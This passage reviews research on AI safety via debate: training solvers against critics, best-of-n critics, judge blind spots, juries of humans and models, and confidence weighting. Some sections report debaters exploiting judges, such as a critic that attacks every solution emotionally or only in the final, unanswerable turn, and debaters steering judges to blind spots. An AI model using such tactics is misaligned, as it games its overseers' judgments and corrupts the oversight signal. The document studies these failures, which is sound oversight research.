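Alice can improve even if Bob makes the judge less reliable, because her training depends on the judge approving right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose the judge at first approves 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Bob then learns to attack every answer, and the figures fall to 30% and 10%. The judge now rejects most right answers, but it still approves them three times as often as wrong ones. The difference has halved from 40 points to 20, so the training signal is weaker but still favors right answers.

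Another team got a similar result in an experiment that Kenton and colleagues compare with their own. That team also trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions before a weaker judge. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional terms, and the judge increasingly rejected correct answers. In longer debates, the critic agreed with the solution at first and then attacked it in the final turn, when nobody could reply.

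Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the problems. The other team's model could already solve most of that team's easier problems and check solutions to them, so the team had to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (words or parts of words). In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, Alice and Bob both still had a lot of mathematics to learn. Kenton and colleagues also used more capable models and adjusted all of the models' parameters.

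This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it separately. In both experiments, the critic wrote after seeing the solutions and gained by getting them rejected, so these features alone can't explain the different results. The word limit might explain them. The other team's critic could write up to 768 tokens, several times as much as Bob could with a 150-word limit, and Kenton and colleagues had seen Bob exploit the judge when he could write freely.

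### Does the critic need training?

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment studied whether an ordinary critic would work as well as one trained to win. To avoid the cost of training, the group imitated its effects by generating many outputs and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 criticisms of each solution, and a weaker model scored every pair.

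The selection method, best-of-n, draws n solutions at random from the pool, allowing repeats, and keeps the one with the highest score. If there are N solutions and k is a solution's rank from the bottom, its chance of selection is

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k−1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of being selected with one draw and an 18% chance with ten. The same method can select the most damaging criticisms, so researchers can strengthen the critic and the solver separately.

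On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score without a critic raised the approval rate but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy and also helped on formal mathematical proofs. But selecting the most damaging criticisms made no measurable difference to accuracy on programming problems, proofs or visual puzzles.

| Solution | Score without a critic | After an ordinary criticism | After the most damaging criticism |
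|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Right | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The ordinary criticism is enough to put the right solution ahead. A stronger one lowers both scores without changing which solution wins.

Some of debate's benefit might have come from using more computation. To check this, Arcadia Alignment gave the solver extra room to think, equal to the length of the longest debate. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but not on formal proofs, where a rebuttal round also lowered accuracy.

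The results appear to conflict with those of Kenton and colleagues. In their preliminary runs, training Alice against a critic that didn't learn worked no better than training her without one, and they concluded that Bob has to learn alongside her. The results may differ because selection treats each question separately, while training can carry a trick that works on one question over to the others, so Alice might eventually learn what a fixed critic always misses.

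There is some evidence that tricks carry over in this way. When the answer key set the rewards, Alice earned much more on training problems than on new ones. With a model as judge, the gap was much smaller. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one problem to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific to particular problems.

Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't capture this kind of learning. Its main analysis covered only 28 questions, the debaters had no private reasoning, and the judge gave its verdict in a single token. The group also says it could have missed small benefits from a stronger critic, so its experiment doesn't settle whether critics need training.

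### What mathematics can't test

Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics because they could use an answer key to measure when the judge was wrong. Debate is meant for tasks without one, such as summarising long documents, doing open-ended research or weighing conflicting values. On these tasks, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from one that is merely persuasive or flattering.

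Even in mathematics, the answer key contains only final answers, so Alice could reach the right number through bad reasoning and still count as accurate. Because the judge and debaters were related models with similar training, the experiment also may not show what would happen if people, or a very different model, judged a far more capable system.

The answer key also helped the researchers design the rules, because it showed them that accuracy collapsed when Bob wrote freely and that a word limit prevented this. Without a key, the same collapse might go unnoticed. Kenton and colleagues suggest using a more powerful model as a stand-in for the truth while smaller models debate and judge. This would reveal mistakes by the smaller judge that the larger model can detect, but not cases where the same argument misleads both.

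## Biased judges and panels of judges (2025–2026)

If training teaches debaters to exploit a judge, a designer can look for a better judge or use several. UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists causes of consistent errors in human rulings, including prior beliefs, limited attention and moral blind spots. It leaves open whether it would help to weight rulings by confidence, pool them or let judges talk to each other before ruling.

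According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic judging errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

### How one blind spot can decide a debate

The outcome of a recursive debate depends on the judge's ruling on the last small claim. Suppose Alice has a sound argument made of 1,024 claims, and the judge rules correctly on 99% of such claims. The other 1% are blind spots, on which the judge always rules wrongly. Bob chooses which claims to challenge, so if he knows the judge well, he can steer the debate to a blind spot and win. An argument of this length contains about ten blind spots on average, and the chance that it contains none is about 1 in 30,000.

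Now suppose a panel decides the last claim by majority vote. Bob needs a claim on which most of the judges are wrong. The table shows the chance that Alice's argument contains at least one such claim.

| Judges | Identical blind spots | One blind spot in ten common to all | Unrelated blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 | Over 99.9% | 72% | 26% |
| 7 | Over 99.9% | 64% | 0.03% |

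Bob can find almost no claim that fools all seven judges if their blind spots are unrelated, but if they all have the same blind spots, the panel is no better than a single judge. Even a small overlap helps Bob a lot, because he needs only one claim that fools every judge, and adding more judges doesn't remove it.

The calculation uses the same reasoning as Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about when a group decides better than one person (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

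### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a rule that allows for blind spots in human judgment instead of trying to remove them. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but nobody has to know which ones. Alice argues for a claim, and Bob may choose up to that fraction of the questions and answer them himself in place of the judge. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that holds up whichever questions Bob chooses.

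Say there are 10,000 possible questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule the judge on 100 of them. If Alice's claim depends on whether a single signature is genuine, he can overrule the judge on that question and she loses, even if she is right. If any one of 300 documents would be enough to prove her claim, he can't overrule the judge on all of them.

Bob could never write out his whole selection for a realistic set of questions. The proposal therefore uses a saved copy of him, as in OpenAI's cross-examination. The copy answers whether it would overrule a given question, and the designer tests it on randomly drawn questions to check that it doesn't overrule too many.

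It is hard to decide which questions to count. People might misjudge only 100 of the 10,000 questions they normally face, but trained debaters could learn to ask those 100 nearly all the time. The designer can instead count the questions that trained debaters ask, but must then assume that people judge almost all of those correctly.

A commenter asked how anyone could set ε when many questions have no known answer. One suggestion in reply was to give some questions to larger teams of experts with more time. Another was to raise ε until the system stopped making progress on its task, then lower it a little.

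### Judges who already have an opinion

Widely held beliefs are an obvious source of shared error. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied such beliefs using 121 claims about COVID-19. They chose the subject because people held strong, differing beliefs about it and experts had checked claims against scientific articles. According to Carro and colleagues, debate outperformed consultancy in that study, but human judges' accuracy rose less than in their own later experiment.

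Carro and colleagues wrote ten questions on each of ten less familiar scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror molecules and supersonic aircraft. Participants first chose which of two general statements they believed, for instance that humans have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific statements, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it paid for exploratory research and gave up. They rated their confidence in this second choice from 0 to 100.

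Participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each giving three speeches of up to 100 words, and chose again. In the consultancy condition, participants questioned a single copy that had been assigned a statement. The study collected 507 human decisions across all conditions.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right beforehand | 41.3% | 51.3% |
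| Right afterwards | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence | Rose from 58 to 68 | Rose from 57 to 73 |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant. Of the people who started with the wrong answer, 35% corrected it after a debate, while only 11% of those who started with the right answer abandoned it. People who talked to a consultant were about as likely to give up a right answer as a wrong one, and they ended up more confident than those who read a debate. The debate group started with more mistakes, so the two groups' final accuracy differed by only nine percentage points.

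Debate weakened the influence of earlier beliefs without removing it. Among participants whose general belief was wrong, accuracy on the specific question rose from 20% to 44%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. Among those whose general belief was right, it rose from 62% to 70%. Neither change was significant on its own.

In another condition, the second question was about a different point on the same subject, to test whether a correction carried over. These participants were right 58.4% of the time, close to the result for ordinary debate but not significantly better than chance.

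Noticing a biased argument may not help a judge much. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) analyses optional explanations that human judges wrote for their rulings. Judges who relied on physical evidence tended to be right more often, but mentioning flaws aimed at people's biases was not associated with accuracy. The samples were small and some cases were harder than others, so this is only weak evidence about what to teach judges.

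### Voting and discussion among people

After the experiment, Carro and colleagues tested voting by forming 72 groups, each of three people who had read the same debate. They compared a plain majority vote with one weighted by each person's stated confidence.

| Rule | Groups right before the debate | Groups right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 31 of 72 (43.1%) | 45 of 72 (62.5%) |
| Weighted vote | 33 of 72 (45.8%) | 47 of 72 (65.3%) |

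Both increases were significant, but weighted voting led only two more groups to the right answer than a plain majority vote did. Much of the improvement came from the debates, since members' individual accuracy rose by 13 percentage points and the groups' accuracy by 19.

Weighting by confidence makes sense only if confident people are more often right. Confident participants were right more often here, at least after a debate. In a larger pool of participants, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more.

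The researchers also had groups of two to four people discuss the debate in a chat room for three to ten minutes. A neutral coordinator encouraged everyone to take part, but they didn't have to reach agreement. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. A designer who wants to weight votes by confidence should therefore probably ask judges how confident they are before the discussion.

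In a hybrid version, one person discussed the debate with two language models. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a statistically significant increase. The researchers had told each model which statement to defend, so the discussion was closer to a second debate than to a jury of people and machines.

### The same debates before model judges

Carro and colleagues gave the debates to language models as well. The models already knew many of the answers.

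| Judge | Right before the debate | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% (significant) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% (significant) |

High starting accuracy left little room for improvement, but it doesn't explain why some judges got worse. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

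The researchers instructed the judge models to hold either the true or the false general belief. Debate then pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards the belief it was given. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the false belief rose from 4% to 20%. Averaged over both beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o became significantly more accurate.

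A model that follows such an instruction may not believe anything the way a person does. Judges were prompted to answer from the assigned point of view but also to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, so some of the results may show how models handle conflicting instructions.

### Panels of models

For the panels, the researchers mostly used three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Members with the true belief outnumbered those with the false belief by one in half of the panels, and were outnumbered by one in the rest. If the debate changed nobody's mind, a majority vote would be right only about half the time. This setup tests whether a panel can overcome a bias that most of its members share, but it provides little evidence about panels of models left to their own opinions.

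With three judges, the accuracy of majority voting rose from 50.5% before the debate to 53.8% after it, and the accuracy of weighted voting rose from 52.5% to 55.3%. Neither change was significant, and panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three.

Other panels discussed the debate in three rounds, in which the judges gave their main points, replied to each other and then gave a final verdict. When the judges had to reach a consensus, the discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the drop came from panels that began with a correct majority, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

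Even when consensus was not required, judges in the minority changed their answers more often than judges in the majority. The table shows how often minority judges switched to the majority's answer, depending on who was right.

| Panel | Minority was right | Minority was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3 copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| 7 copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 mixed judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
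| 7 mixed judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, correct minorities yielded to the majority more often than incorrect ones. Carro and colleagues suggest this could challenge the 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. That interpretation is uncertain because the difference in three-judge panels was not significant after accounting for the judges' confidence. Another possible explanation is that models told to hold the false belief held it more firmly.

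The mixed panels did better. With seven judges, the debate lowered accuracy from 61.3% to 58.3%, but discussion then raised it significantly, to 64.3%, for a net gain of only three points. These judges differed in both their underlying models and the personal characteristics assigned in their prompts, so the experiment can't show which difference helped. The researchers did not test voting in mixed panels.

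Two 2026 papers suggest that different models can share many of the same mistakes, though neither result comes from a debate between trained opponents. *SLMJury* tested small language models as judges of whether answers were correct. The best of its ten three-model juries scored 89.61%, while the best single judge scored 89.55% at a third of the cost. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compares language models with a different kind of automated judge, called Jev. On 83 items that Jev got confidently wrong, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer 82 times, though some of these apparent errors may be faults in the reference answers.

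### The judges that automated training depends on

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list limited attention and throughput among the main bottlenecks in human supervision. Automated debate training avoids these bottlenecks by using model judges, but they gained least in the October 2026 experiment. Carro and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that the benefits for people extend to fully automated training.

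A model judge can still provide useful rewards on some tasks. In the mathematics training by Kenton and colleagues, a fixed model judge rewarded Alice more reliably when it read Bob's criticism. It could check his algebra, whereas a judge deciding whether a country once banned supersonic flights has to rely on its prior knowledge and on which debater seems credible. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, reports gains over consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of capability. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that the gap in capability between judge and debater may also need to be neither too small nor too large. They are tentative because they did not vary the gap directly.

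Their human results also come from easier conditions than training would create. The questions covered ten subjects and needed little reasoning, and no outside expert had verified the statements. Each person judged only one debate, so the study can't show whether judges improve with practice or grow careless. The debaters were untrained and defended assigned statements, so it didn't test whether a jury would withstand the worst claims debaters could steer it towards. Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider that question crucial.
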